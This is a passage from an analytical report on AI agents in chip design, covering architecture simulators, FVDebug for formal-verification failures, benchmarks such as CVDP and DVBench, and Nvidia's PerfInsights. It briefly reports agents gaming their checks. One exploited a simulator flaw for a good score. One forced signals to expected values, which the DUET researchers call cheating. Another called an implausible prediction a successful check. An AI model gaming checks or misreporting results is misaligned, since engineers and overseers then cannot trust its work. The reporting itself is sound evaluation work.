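| Names, no critic | 718.9 | 709.9 | 58 |
| Names and critic | 744.2 | 713.8 | 128 |
| No names, critic | 781.0 | 719.3 | 151 |
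| No names, no critic | 819.9 | 750.1 | 194 |

Without a critic, knowing the names cut the average time by 12% and the number of trials by 70%, from 194 to 58. If each trial took six hours, one processor would need about seven weeks to run 194 trials and two weeks to run 58.

Judging by the logs, the agent also seems to have used knowledge of hardware. In one run with names, it decided the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more cores. A task that depends on memory then slowed down, and the agent dropped the idea on its next turn. Without names, it wrote only about coordinates and random variation.

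But the agent with names had also read the simulator's code and learned from it that changing the shape of the matrix units added no area. The other agent presumably couldn't see that code, since it would have revealed the names. Some of the 12% may therefore come from reading the code rather than from knowing about chips.

Sharan and colleagues conclude that a critic can make up for most of the missing knowledge, but this holds only for the best runs, where the critic closed 31 microseconds of the 40-microsecond gap between the two agents. The average gap was 101 microseconds, of which the critic closed 39. The average matters more to a team that can do only one run. Each version had only five or six runs, so either figure could change with more.

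The best design was 5.4% faster than a simulated H200, a much newer Nvidia GPU. As the team points out, this doesn't make it a better chip, because they tuned it for nine calculations, while an H200 has to run everything its buyers need.

### Taking the simulator away

In all of these tests, people gave the agent a working simulator. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varies this help across three levels. The benchmark, from Harvard and MIT, has 20 tasks on processors, memory, AI accelerators and communication between chips. At the first level, the agent can submit designs repeatedly and see their measured results. At the second, it gets the simulator's source code and has to set up its own experiments. At the third, it gets only a description of the workload and must predict how its design will perform.

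The table gives average performance relative to a standard or published design for each task. Values above 1 are improvements, and the figures in brackets are the share of tasks on which the agent beat that design.

| Agent | Ready-made simulator | Simulator code only | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
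| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

In one task, the measurements helped GPT-5.5 correct a bad choice. Eight chips connected in a ring had to add up their data and share the total. The agent started with a simple method that took 15,775 cycles. It then tried one with fewer steps, which took 64,772 cycles because the data had to travel further around the ring. After that one measurement, it went back to the first method and split the data into smaller pieces so that transfers could overlap, which cut the time to 10,188 cycles.

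GPT-5.5 did even better on average when it had only the code, scoring 1.88, though this depends heavily on one task. On that task, it wrote a script that tried many configurations and beat the reference design by a factor of 18.75, whereas it had only matched that design with the ready-made simulator. If it had only matched the design again, its average would have been about 1.6. It did, however, beat the reference design on more tasks with only the code than with the simulator.

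Without a simulator, only GPT-5.5 stayed above 1. The agents made 80 attempts at this level, and 56 produced a valid design, but 31 of those were worse than the reference. In 19 of the 31, the agent had predicted an improvement. For example, GPT-5.5 expected its memory controller to move 41.8 gigabytes a second, against 38.6 for the reference, but the simulator measured 62.9 for its design and 72.5 for the reference. The three other agents chose the same communication method for five different workloads, so they don't seem to have used the workload descriptions much.

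Each agent had one run per task and level, and GPT-5.5 used different supporting software from the others, so small differences in the table mean little. But the drop between the first and third levels is large for every agent. None of the tasks involves choosing a GPU's overall plan. Stronger models have since come out and may predict performance better.

### From public tests to Nvidia

Public simulators leave out much of what a modern GPU does. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, reports that LLMCompass cannot represent kernel fusion. Kernel fusion runs several steps of a calculation as one program, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. A search that uses LLMCompass could therefore devote chip area to memory channels that real software wouldn't need. The paper's own simulator came within about 1 to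 9% of measured times on the A100 and H100, but nobody can measure its error for a chip that hasn't been built.

Agents can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. *ArchAgent* (2026) reports that agents designed rules for which data to remove from a full cache. In two days, they produced a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on a set of Google workloads. In another case, an agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. If the invented example did not count the cache's area, an agent would soon fill the chip with cache.

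Nvidia has an advantage in both accuracy and speed because it has NVArchSim and can compare simulated results with its own chips. But a faster simulator also reduces the need for a clever agent, because ordinary search methods can then run thousands of trials.

A more serious problem is that people chose the parameters in LUMINA, MicroEvo and the Microsoft Research test, so an agent could change the number of matrix units but could not invent a new kind of unit. If Sankaralingam is right that large companies already cover the parameter settings well, these tests measure progress where Nvidia needs the least help. There is much less evidence on whether agents can invent new structures. In ArchEval's code-writing tasks, a language model acting as judge rated one of 72 submissions as new, and that design was 9% slower than the standard one.

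The simulated workload may also be out of date by the time the chip is on sale. Dally has said that new AI models change the balance of compute, memory and communication. If the next generation of AI models in the invented example had to fetch 50% more data, design 4, the winner, would take 165 ms and design 3 would take 150 ms. The agent would have picked the slower design for those models, even though its search was correct.

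Sankaralingam replies that human architects predict badly too. For example, an AI model answers a prompt in two phases. Computing speed limits how fast it reads the prompt, and memory limits how fast it writes the answer. He argues that chipmakers could have worked this out years earlier from simple calculations, yet they kept selling one design for both phases. He proposes exploring designs faster so that architects can decide later, when they know more about the workloads.

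This would help, but exploration is only the first stage of a chip project. Suppose exploration takes 12 months of a three-year project. If agents cut that to one month, architects would still have to look 25 months ahead, because verification and manufacture would take as long as before.

### Discarding poor designs early

Agents could be useful without picking the best design if they reliably removed bad options and left the rest to people. In the invented example, design 1 is the slowest under both the old and the new workload, so discarding it is safe whichever forecast is right. It is also 36% slower than design 4 under the old workload, so a simulator error of 10% is unlikely to matter. Designs 3 and 4 differ by only 9%, so an architect should keep both for a closer look.

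The agents in these tests could probably filter design ideas if they had a rough simulator, but they judge designs poorly without one. In ArchEval, GPT-5.5 wrote its own performance models to rank its candidate designs. The typical agreement between these models and the simulator was +0.20 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that filters this badly would reject many good ideas, and nobody would notice because rejected designs aren't simulated.

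Agents may be able to build the rough simulator themselves. *Rosetta* (Sankaralingam, 2026) describes a system in which agents read a paper about a chip and write a small program that estimates the chip's performance from basic quantities such as clock speed and memory bandwidth. The agents are not allowed to use the results reported in the chip paper as inputs. Other agents check the formulas and code. The process runs three times, and another agent chooses the best version. It typically takes 72 minutes, compared with weeks for a person.

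In one run, the program predicted that a chip would run five to six times faster than its designers had reported. The agent called this a successful check, but the selecting agent rejected the run.

Experts gave Rosetta's formulas 4 or 5 out of 5 for 10 of 12 well-known papers. Six research groups also tried Rosetta on their own work, and one evaluator said it might have helped them drop weak ideas sooner. But Rosetta would probably do worse on an architect's first sketch, when discarding ideas saves the most work, because a sketch describes a design in far less detail than a finished paper.

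## Benchmark tests of AI on formal verification failures

An architecture agent has to rely on a simulator's estimate of a chip's speed. Formal verification can give an agent a firmer answer: a proof or a counterexample. But a counterexample only shows that something went wrong, so the engineer still has to find the cause, often by tracing dozens of signals back through many cycles.

Debugging a single formal verification failure can take hours or days, according to *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an experimental Nvidia system that traces the failure, explains it and proposes a change to the RTL.

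### How FVDebug works

FVDebug's first stage uses Jasper, a commercial formal tool from Cadence, rather than a language model. Starting from the failed property, it finds which signals caused the failure, then what caused those signals, and so on, going back up to 20 cycles. The result is a graph in which each point is a signal's value in one cycle, and each arrow leads from a cause to its effect.

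A language model then goes through the graph a few points at a time, with the relevant RTL and parts of the specification in its prompt. For every signal, it must give at least two reasons to suspect a fault and at least two to think the signal is normal before giving it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The team added this rule because models tend to accept any signal that behaves as the RTL specifies, even when the RTL itself is wrong.

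FVDebug starts a possible explanation from each suspicious signal. The model chooses which neighbouring points to examine next, collects evidence for and against the explanation, and adjusts its confidence. It examines about 15 to 20 points per explanation, whereas a full search to the same depth would cover more than 100. FVDebug follows several explanations at once, so one bad early guess doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

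Finally, FVDebug prompts the model for fixes in several ways, for example with all the findings or with only the most likely cause. It discards any fix meant to replace code that isn't in the design, and ranks a fix higher if several prompts led to it. Jasper then checks the changed design. If the property still fails, FVDebug can try the next fix on the list.

### The accumulator example

The paper's main example is an accumulator, a small circuit that adds up incoming numbers in groups of four. The signal `valid_in` is on when a new number arrives, and `valid_out` is on when a finished total is ready. A counter runs from 0 to 3. The property that failed requires `valid_out` to be on in the cycle after a new number arrives while the counter is at 3.

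Two lines of the RTL matter here (`|` means "or", `&` and `&&` mean "and", and `!` means "not"):

`ready_add = valid_out | !valid_in`

`end_cnt = ready_add && (count == 3)`

In the counterexample, the counter is at 3, `valid_in` is on and `valid_out` is off. Both halves of the first line are false, so `ready_add` is off. This keeps `end_cnt` off, and `valid_out` never comes on. The second line is correct, but the first is the wrong way round because it makes the circuit wait just when a number arrives.

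Bai and colleagues gave the model this signal, `ready_add`, with and without the rule about arguing both sides. Without the rule, the model found no bug because it compared the signal with the faulty line of RTL, which also implied that the signal should be off. With the rule, it identified that a "ready" signal should not depend on the absence of input, and gave a suspicion score of 0.70.

The top-ranked explanation in FVDebug's final report on the accumulator, with 48.5% confidence, places the fault in the control logic in general. The second, with 46.9%, correctly identifies the condition in `ready_add`, but part of its evidence is wrong. It attributes the circuit's failure to add to a lack of input, although the faulty line turns `ready_add` on whenever there is no input. An engineer would still find the right line quickly from this report.

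Deciding what that line should say is harder. Bai and colleagues also presented the example in conference slides, where an engineer traces the signals back to `ready_add` and asks, "What is the intended behavior of the design?" The engineer changes the line to `!valid_out | valid_in`. FVDebug changes it to `valid_in & !valid_out`, which the paper presents as correct. The table shows that the two versions are not equivalent (1 means `ready_add` is on).

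| `valid_in` | `valid_out` | Faulty line | Engineer's line | FVDebug's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both corrections repair the third row, which is the case in the counterexample. They disagree in the first and last rows.

The last row matters when numbers arrive without a pause. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, one per cycle, and `valid_out` stays on for one cycle after each group. With the engineer's line, the first two totals are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26. With FVDebug's line, the circuit skips the 5 because it arrives while the first total is on the output. The second total is 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30, and the circuit continues to skip every fifth number.

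The engineer's line has the opposite weakness. In the first row, it turns on `ready_add` even though no number has arrived. Another RTL line uses `ready_add` directly as the signal to add and count, so the circuit would apparently count an idle cycle as an input. This is harmless if the sender never pauses.

Both versions still satisfy the property, which applies only when the counter is at 3 and a number arrives. By then the previous total has already left the output, so only the third row is relevant, and both lines give 1 there. Even the simpler line `ready_add = valid_in` would pass, and it would neither lose numbers nor count idle cycles.

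Somebody has to write more properties to tell the versions apart. A property requiring the circuit to add every number that arrives would rule out FVDebug's line, and one requiring it to add nothing when no number arrives would rule out the engineer's. The formal tool can check both properties, but it can't determine which one the designer wanted.

### The test on 38 failures

Bai and colleagues tested FVDebug on 38 failures from a public collection of small hardware designs, each with a fix that a person had checked. Every method used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025. The simplest method gave the model the counterexample, the RTL and the property in one prompt. Another listed the signals in time order but built no graph. The rest were FVDebug with a part removed and the full system.

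| Method | Explanation score | Fixed at first try | Fixed within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.783 | 23 (60.5%) | 25 (65.8%) |
| Signals in order of time | 0.474 | 24 (63.2%) | 31 (81.6%) |
| FVDebug, no arguing both sides | 0.953 | 24 (63.2%) | 33 (86.8%) |
| FVDebug, no following of explanations | 0.795 | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| FVDebug, one fix prompt | 0.956 | 26 (68.4%) | 29 (76.3%) |
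| FVDebug, complete | 0.956 | 27 (71.1%) | 33 (86.8%) |

The fourth row has no counts because its rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 38. They fit 18 and 23 out of 28, so that version may have run on fewer cases, and its fix rates may not be comparable with the others.

The complete system fixed four more failures on the first try than the direct prompt, which could easily be luck. Suppose FVDebug fixed everything the direct prompt fixed, plus those four. If the two methods were equally good, all four differing cases would favour the same method about one time in eight. The lead of eight within five tries is more convincing.

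However, most of that second lead doesn't depend on the graph. Listing the signals in time order raised the number of fixes within five tries from 25 to 31, and the rest of FVDebug added two more. The rule about arguing both sides made no difference within five tries, but it may have helped the system put a working fix first, since first-try fixes rose from 24 to 27. Using several fix prompts fixed one more failure on the first try and four more within five, which makes sense because varied prompts produce a more varied list of fixes.

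The explanation scores call for more caution than the fix results, because Jasper tested the fixes, while a language model graded the explanations against the known cause. The 0.956 is the average grade for the best explanation on each list, regardless of rank, so it doesn't mean that FVDebug found the cause in 95.6% of cases.

Part of FVDebug's lead may also come from the format of its reports, which always include a timeline of the failure. The grade was the average of four marks, for relevance, precision, correctness and the timeline, and the grader had instructions to reward detailed timelines. An answer that named the exact fault but had no timeline could get 0.75, close to the direct prompt's 0.783.

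The scores don't correspond very well to the number of fixes either. Listing the signals in time order gave by far the worst explanations but more fixes than the direct prompt. A model may be able to repair a line of code without explaining the failure well, at least in small designs, where few lines could contain the bug.

Two of the same researchers, Bai and Ren (2025), then tried to make the system learn from experience. In *Learning to Debug*, a language model turns solved failures into short lessons, each with a note on when it applies, and arranges them in a tree. For a new failure, the model looks up the few lessons that seem to fit. According to Zheng and colleagues, this raised the first-try success rate of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, from 72.7% to 84.7% on 183 failures. These failures came from modules that had supplied no lessons, so the model wasn't just recalling an old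 fix.

Another system, AssertSolver, reached 88.5% by training a model on right and wrong repairs. Most of its 915 test cases came from a generator, so the result isn't directly comparable with FVDebug's on the 38 human-checked ones. But both projects suggest that FVDebug would now score higher than in 2025 if it had a better model or a memory.

### Larger designs

Bai and colleagues also tried FVDebug on two known failures in CVA6, an open-source processor. In one, a misaligned request made the memory management unit report the same error twice. In the other, an error and a reply from the cache arrived together, and the load-store unit responded with an ID that matched no request. The first case involved 695 lines of code and the second involved 1,918.

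FVDebug's explanations scored 0.713 on average, compared with 0.575 for the direct prompt. Without the stage that follows explanations through the graph, the score fell to 0.300, so that stage may matter more when a failure crosses several modules. These averages come from only two failures, so one bad explanation could change any of them a lot. The team reported no automatic fixes for CVA6 and left multi-line repairs for later work.

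The last two cases came from Nvidia's own designs, which had 560,202 and 554,983 lines of code. FVDebug took 4 minutes 12 seconds on the first and 6 minutes 7 seconds on the second. An expert who had independently worked out the causes of both failures called FVDebug's first answer an excellent match and its second a strong one.

Both faults were in the test setup. In the first case, the testbench counted the tokens inside the design by adding up those in four queues, but it left out the path through which tokens entered, so the count was wrong even though the chip was behaving correctly.

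The second case is much like the invented queue from the start. A queue overflowed because requests kept arriving when it was full. On the real chip, the sender would have stopped, since it needs a credit for every request. But a formal tool tries every possible input unless an engineer rules some out, and no constraint covered the credits. FVDebug attributed the overflow to a failure to hold back the sender rather than a breach of the credit rules, but it identified the right signal and recommended adding the missing constraint.

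Finding such faults is useful because an engineer who mistakes a false alarm for a real bug may spend a day looking for an error in correct RTL, or even change it unnecessarily. Still, neither case shows that FVDebug can find a design bug in a chip of this size, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the repair rates from the 38 small failures to the large designs.

The line counts also overstate the size of the language model's task. In the first case, 163 Jasper queries about causes reduced the half-million lines to a graph of 189 points, and the model then needed only 25 calls. In the second case, the graph had 80 points. This is a good way to handle a huge design, but it works only if the graph includes the cause. With the standard limit of 20 cycles, the graph would not include a request that went missing 300 cycles before the failure.

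The paper also doesn't report how long the expert took on the same two failures. Four minutes is impressive if the expert needed two days, but much less so if an experienced engineer would have suspected a missing constraint within 15 minutes. The 4 and 6 minutes also exclude the time an engineer needs to check FVDebug's answer.

### Writing the properties and tests

Engineers need a written property before they can debug its failure. *FVEval* (2024), by Nvidia researchers, tests how well models write properties as SystemVerilog assertions. In 79 of its 571 cases, a model has to turn an expert's description into an assertion. Another 300 cases use machine-generated descriptions. In the other 192, the model is given only the RTL and has to write an assertion that a formal tool can prove.

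A newer system called ProofLoop did better on this last part than the models in the original test, although it used a smaller model. It can look up pieces of the RTL, query Jasper about the design's structure, and revise an assertion after a failed proof. *From Language to Logic* (2026), the paper on ProofLoop, reports that the complete system got 82.0% of assertions right, compared with 64.7% without feedback from proofs and 36.1% without any of the tools.

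However, an assertion that a model derives from the RTL can treat a bug as correct behavior. Given the faulty accumulator, a model could write that `ready_add` is off whenever a number arrives and no total is on the output. The tool would prove this at once, because the assertion describes what the faulty line does, and the proof would then help to keep the bug in the design. An assertion that catches the bug has to come from the specification or from someone who knows what the circuit is for.

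Agents also do better when they can experiment. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent ten properties to prove about an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requests goes first. The agent proved three with only the formal tool's reports, and six when it could also run simulations and replay counterexamples.

In one of the three extra successes, the agent replaced an empty proof. It had first proved a property that held only because its condition never occurred, much as "if the queue holds twenty items, the light is green" is true of a queue that can't hold twenty. It then found a version that tested something by experimenting. The trial covered one small design, with one attempt per property. Smith and colleagues also had to watch for cheating, because the agent sometimes forced other signals to the expected values when asked to reproduce a counterexample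 through the circuit's inputs.

Nvidia's broader test set, Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), has 783 problems in 13 categories, including fixing bugs and writing test inputs, checkers and assertions. When it came out, no model solved more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) reports that models were especially weak at verification tasks such as writing testbenches.

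Scores have risen quickly since then. Nvidia reports that the ACE-RTL agent with Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 97.1% across nine categories, including all four of those verification tasks. The same agent averaged 95.2% with the open model Kimi K2.6 and 92.1% with GLM 5.2, so most of the result doesn't depend on Nvidia's model. The agent makes a large difference. In one comparison, Nemotron solved 65.7% of the tasks alone and 100% inside the agent.

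The 34% figure is for single attempts, while the agent that scored 97% can correct its work after each check, so the gap doesn't measure an improvement in what a model knows. NVIDIA's account of the newer scores doesn't make clear whether those checks still included the benchmark's own tests, as they did in the original ACE-RTL experiments.

Published CVDP scores can also exclude verification entirely. *ChipCraftBrain*, a system for writing RTL, ran on only 302 of the 783 problems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) explains that 187 of the others involve testbenches or assertions and need a commercial simulator to score them. A high score on those 302 problems, which average 43 lines of code, doesn't measure how well a system checks designs.

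A June 2026 version of the test set added 100 problems based on more than 40 open-source projects, with larger designs and bugs planted by hand, according to *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* by Si2, an industry association for chip design. In July, Si2 opened a public leaderboard that marks which results have been independently verified (Berke, 2026, *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*). This should make scores easier to compare.

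*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a much harder test. It gives agents 95 complete verification jobs, on designs of 142 to 22,722 lines. The agent receives a specification and has to list the features to check, plan the tests and build the whole testbench, including a reference model that predicts the right outputs. The agent can run the design in a simulator but can't see the RTL or its own score.

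To succeed, the testbench must accept the correct design, exercise enough of it, predict its outputs exactly and catch bugs in altered copies. The researchers made ten such copies for each job. In one, a queue drops an item that is identical to the one before it. A testbench that never sends the same item twice in a row will miss this bug, however many items it sends.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded at 20 of the 95 jobs, or 21.05%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 16. Failures often began with the feature list, because an agent that leaves out a requirement there won't test it later. Some testbenches exercised most of a design and still missed its bugs.

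DVBench covers simulation, and its all-or-nothing marking is strict, since a testbench that fails one requirement may still save an engineer a lot of work. But it is closer to a real assignment than CVDP because it doesn't divide the job into small questions. The gap between 97% and 21% suggests that agents are now very good at well-defined pieces of verification and much worse at deciding what needs checking.

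### Who does what

In their October 2026 survey, Zheng and colleagues similarly found that language models work best when they interpret specifications, suggest candidates and decide what to try next, while simulators, solvers and formal tools supply the evidence. FVDebug divides the work this way. Jasper finds the failure and its causes, the model suggests what they mean, and Jasper tests the fix.

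The reason is that the two kinds of program make different mistakes. A language model can use the word "ready" to guess what a signal is for, but it can also state a wrong answer confidently. A formal tool doesn't guess, but it can't use the word's meaning either. If the model suggests ten fixes and nine are nonsense, the tool can reject those nine using some computing time. It can't reject a fix that satisfies every property but breaks a requirement nobody wrote down, as the accumulator shows.

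In one experiment in the survey, Qayyum and colleagues planted 30 bugs in three circuits and had a model repair them using the specifications. It repaired all 25 logic bugs but none of the five in which a constant had the wrong value, because the specifications didn't include the right values. An engineer would have had to get them from the designer.

### Proving designs faster

FVDebug helps explain why a proof failed, which is one part of the faster proving that Dally wants. It doesn't help with a proof that runs for three days and then runs out of memory, and it can't detect a missing property.

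The time these tools could save is also limited. If verification engineers spend 47% of their time on debugging, as in the 2024 industry survey, a tool that halved debugging time would free a little under a quarter of their working time. Formal counterexamples account for only part of that debugging. Much of the rest starts from failed simulations, and Bai and colleagues hope to extend their method to those.

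Other researchers use language models to help with the proof itself. A tool may fail to prove that the invented queue never overflows because its analysis includes impossible states, such as one in which the item count is 3 but the addresses are ten slots apart. A helper property that ties the count to the addresses rules these states out, and the proof may then succeed quickly. Engineers usually have to come up with such properties. Zheng and colleagues describe CIII, a system in which a model suggests them, a formal tool tests each one, and any counterexample goes back to the model. Its developers used it to verify several RISC-V processors, so it is closer than FVDebug to what Dally described.

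A language model can also improve the formal tool. In IC3-Evolve, it rewrites the rules that guide the tool's search, and the developers keep a change only if the tool's proofs and counterexamples pass a separate check. The finished tool runs without a language model, so a chip team could use it without having to trust one.

Automating the whole process is harder. Zheng and colleagues report that Saarthi, a group of agents that plans the verification, writes properties and handles failures, completes about 40% of the work from start to finish without human help.

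None of these three projects is Nvidia's. Nvidia's FVDebug came out six months before Dally's remarks at GTC, so it may be one of the things he had in mind. The paper shows that Nvidia's researchers had a working prototype and had tried it on two real failures. It doesn't report how many verification teams use FVDebug or whether it helped any block finish formal verification sooner.

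## A working team's report on multi-GPU simulations

Selvan and Rajan (2026), two Nvidia engineers in Austin, report in *Real-Time Performance Insights* that the company's verification teams use another debugging system, PerfInsights, which finds performance faults in the links between GPUs before manufacture. The programme of DVCon U.S. (2026), a conference for verification engineers, lists their talk on 4 March in Santa Clara, the same month as Dally's remarks at GTC.

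A chip with a performance fault gives the right results too slowly. Every data packet arrives intact, so a test that only compares outputs with the functional model will pass. *A Modern Debug Paradigm*, by AMD engineers Kumar and Chan (2026), explains that performance tests are harder to debug than functional tests because they usually have few built-in checks to point to the cause.

### Credit-based flow control

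In the invented queue, the "full" signal can stop the cores immediately because everything is on one chip. A stop signal between two GPUs takes longer to arrive, and packets already on their way could overflow the receiver's buffer.

Credits solve this problem. The sender starts with one credit for each slot in the receiver's buffer, spends one on every packet, and stops when it has none left. Each time the receiver empties a slot, it sends a credit back. The buffer can't overflow, but the sender may have to wait, which engineers call backpressure. A credit is out of use from the moment the sender spends it until it returns, so:

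maximum speed = number of credits × packet size ÷ round-trip time

Suppose the buffer has 16 slots for packets of 64 bytes, and a credit takes 130 nanoseconds to come back. The sender can send at most 1,024 bytes every 130 nanoseconds, or 7.88 gigabytes per second (GB/s). If the round trip grows to 147 nanoseconds, the limit falls to 6.97 GB/s. Two more slots would raise it to 7.84 GB/s.

### The three layers of PerfInsights

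Engineers normally investigate a slow link by studying waveforms. A simulation of a full GPU runs for three to four weeks, and its waveforms can take up 500 gigabytes to 2 terabytes and need weeks of further processing. As a result, Nvidia's teams at first analysed only about 10% of their tests.

The first layer of PerfInsights replaces most of these recordings with trackers, small pieces of SystemVerilog code inside the simulation. One tracker writes a line of text whenever a packet passes from one block to the next, and another records the credits. Both use the same clock, so an engineer can check whether a packet slowed down just when the credits ran out. A full-chip run produces 2 to 20 gigabytes of these traces. Selvan and Rajan report no effect on simulation speed in some places and an effect of under 0.1% in another. A 0.1% slowdown would add only about half an hour to a three-week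 run.

The second layer consists of ordinary Perl and Python analysis programs that an engineer can run without any AI. One reads the expected bandwidth (the amount of data a link should carry per second) from the architects' spreadsheets and from constants in the hardware code. Another measures the actual bandwidth, both overall and in successive time windows. Others find long waits for credits, show how long packets spend in each block, and calculate whether a buffer is large enough.

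In the third layer, a language model chooses which programs to run and combines their results. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that gives a model a list of the available tools and the inputs they need. An engineer asks Anthropic's model Claude or the AI code editor Cursor to debug a slow test. The model checks the test's settings and symptoms, picks the programs, runs them and writes a diagnosis.

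The model can also use retrieval to search Nvidia's architecture specifications in Confluence, a system for shared documents, and the company's bug database for similar failures. It reaches each source through a separate MCP connection. Its report can then include the relevant part of the specification and the fix that worked last time.

General models also helped to build the system. Experienced engineers first studied traces from known failures and wrote down the patterns, such as a shortage of credits followed by backpressure. They turned these patterns into simple programs, then used Claude to extend them and write new ones. Selvan and Rajan list GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Cursor and some unnamed specialised assistants among their tools. They estimate that the models cut a two-day programming job to between two and four hours. The team accepted a program only if its results were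 within 1% of experts' manual measurements.

### An undersized buffer

In the first of three published cases, two parts of the system were writing data to each other and the bandwidth was 11% too low. The bandwidth program divided the run into windows and found that the bandwidth fell from 7.84 to 6.98 GB/s in the third window.

The model then ran the program that looks up the expected bandwidth, which confirmed the 11% shortfall. The credit program showed that the receiving side had run out of credits in the same window, and the buffer calculator showed that the receive buffer was too small for the required speed and delay. The team fixed the fault by enlarging the buffer.

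The last step matters because a shortage of credits can come from too few buffer slots or from credits that take too long to return. In the invented link, two more slots restore the speed in either case. If a design mistake caused the extra 17 nanoseconds, the larger buffer would hide the mistake and waste silicon on every chip. An engineer therefore has to check whether the delay is normal before accepting the fix.

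Selvan and Rajan say the diagnosis took 8 minutes, compared with three to four days by hand. With eight-hour working days, that is 180 to 240 times faster. They don't say whether the manual time was measured on this fault or estimated.

### A credit bug and a false alarm

The second case is an example of slow credits. The link reached 7.9 GB/s when it carried only writes, but 7.3 GB/s when half the traffic was reads. Requests and responses travel in separate virtual channels, which share the same wires but have their own credits. The program's figures for each channel showed requests waiting while responses had spare credits.

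The circuit that returned credits visited the channels in turn. It paused for an extra cycle at the response channel even when it had no credits to return there, so the request channel got its credits late. The fix was to skip any channel with no credits waiting. This diagnosis took 10 minutes, compared with a week by hand.

In the third case, a link ran at 7.6 GB/s instead of the expected 7.8, although reads and writes each made up half of the traffic overall, as planned. The balance kept shifting from window to window, and reads made up 55% of the traffic in some. The cause was a part of the testbench that stood in for the memory and held its responses too long. The hardware was correct, as it was in the two Nvidia failures that FVDebug diagnosed. Selvan and Rajan report that this case took 12 minutes instead of one to two weeks.

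### Recalculating the gains

The table shows the main figures that Selvan and Rajan report for their teams. The last column gives each gain recalculated as a range, from the least to the most favourable pairing of the numbers, counting a week as 40 working hours.

| Measure | Before | With PerfInsights | Claimed gain | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests analysed | 10% | 100% | 10 times | 10 times |
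| Time to root cause | 2–4 weeks | 1–4 hours | 50–80 times | 20–160 times |
| Engineers' hours per issue | 40–80 | 1–2 | 40–80 times | 20–80 times |
| Right at first attempt | 60% | 97–98% | 63% better | 1.6 times |
| False positives | 15% | 1–3% | 6 times | 5–15 times |
| Storage for 1,000 tests | 500 GB–2 TB | 50–200 GB | 10 times | 2.5–40 times |

The claimed gains are possible, but some depend on generous assumptions about which manual times correspond to which assisted times. Engineers' hours fall 80-fold only if the longest manual job becomes the shortest assisted one. If the 40-hour jobs now take one hour and the 80-hour jobs take two, the saving is 40-fold for both.

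The paper also contains several figures for the speed of debugging. Selvan and Rajan claim a tenfold reduction in debugging time in one passage and describe the work as 80 times faster in another, but they don't explain the difference.

Both figures could be roughly right if one is an average over all faults and the other applies only to familiar ones. Selvan and Rajan acknowledge that PerfInsights can't find the cause of a completely new kind of failure by itself, and that engineers sometimes still need waveforms. Suppose every issue used to take 60 hours. If nine out of ten now take an hour and a half and the tenth still takes 60 hours, the average is 7.35 hours. Engineers would then debug familiar faults 40 times faster, but their total debugging time would fall only about eightfold.

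A third claim is of time savings of 100 to 200 times in full-chip work. A three-week simulation that used to be followed by weeks of debugging is now followed by a 10-minute diagnosis. If the debugging used to take three weeks, the time from starting the test to knowing the cause falls by half, from six weeks to three, because the simulation takes as long as before.

The accuracy figures are hard to judge because Selvan and Rajan don't give the number of diagnoses or explain how they decided which were right. They also don't define a false positive. If it means a healthy test that the system wrongly flags, the lower rate may not reduce the engineers' workload. A rate of 15% produced up to 15 false alarms when the teams analysed 100 tests out of 1,000, while a rate of 1 to 3% across all 1,000 produces 10 to 30.

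### Lighter traces or a language model

Most of these gains probably come from the trackers rather than the language model. Even without a model, the trackers would let the teams analyse every test, use less storage and avoid waiting weeks for waveforms.

The analysis programs also account for much of the faster diagnosis. Engineers who prefer not to use the AI can run a program with a single command and get a root cause in 3 to 10 minutes, according to Selvan and Rajan. In the three cases, the full system with the model took 8 to 12 minutes.

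The model saves time when the engineer doesn't know which program to run or how to combine the results. Suppose an issue used to take 60 hours. An experienced engineer with the new traces might spend 100 minutes on it, running four programs for 10 minutes each and thinking for an hour. If the model does the same job in 10 minutes, it saves another hour and a half, but the traces and programs have already saved more than 58 hours.

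A junior engineer would gain more from the model. Selvan and Rajan write that a full performance analysis used to require a senior engineer who knew the tools well, but junior engineers and test planners can now ask for one in ordinary language. Dally made a similar argument for ChipNeMo. But Selvan and Rajan give no figures on how well junior engineers do with the system.

The model's searches of specifications and old bugs could also help senior engineers. In the manual process, issues passed between the architecture, RTL and verification teams, and each handoff could hold them up. If the model finds the expected delay in a specification, the verification engineer may not need to wait for an architect to answer. Somebody still has to agree to a larger buffer and change the RTL, although Selvan and Rajan claim that the system removes this coordination entirely.

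Nvidia also still uses waveforms. NVIDIA (2026) listed a talk by Selvan in its programme for the July 2026 Design Automation Conference on how to store waveforms without making debugging harder. Presumably the team still needs them often enough for their size to be a problem.

### Comparing before and after

Selvan and Rajan built the system they evaluated. They compared their teams' work before and after its introduction, but had no control group, meaning a similar team that continued without it.

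The three cases describe specific faults and fixes, so they are good evidence that the system can diagnose real problems in Nvidia's simulations. The rise from 10% to 100% of tests is also fairly easy to believe, because a team can count its tests and the smaller traces are an obvious reason for the change.

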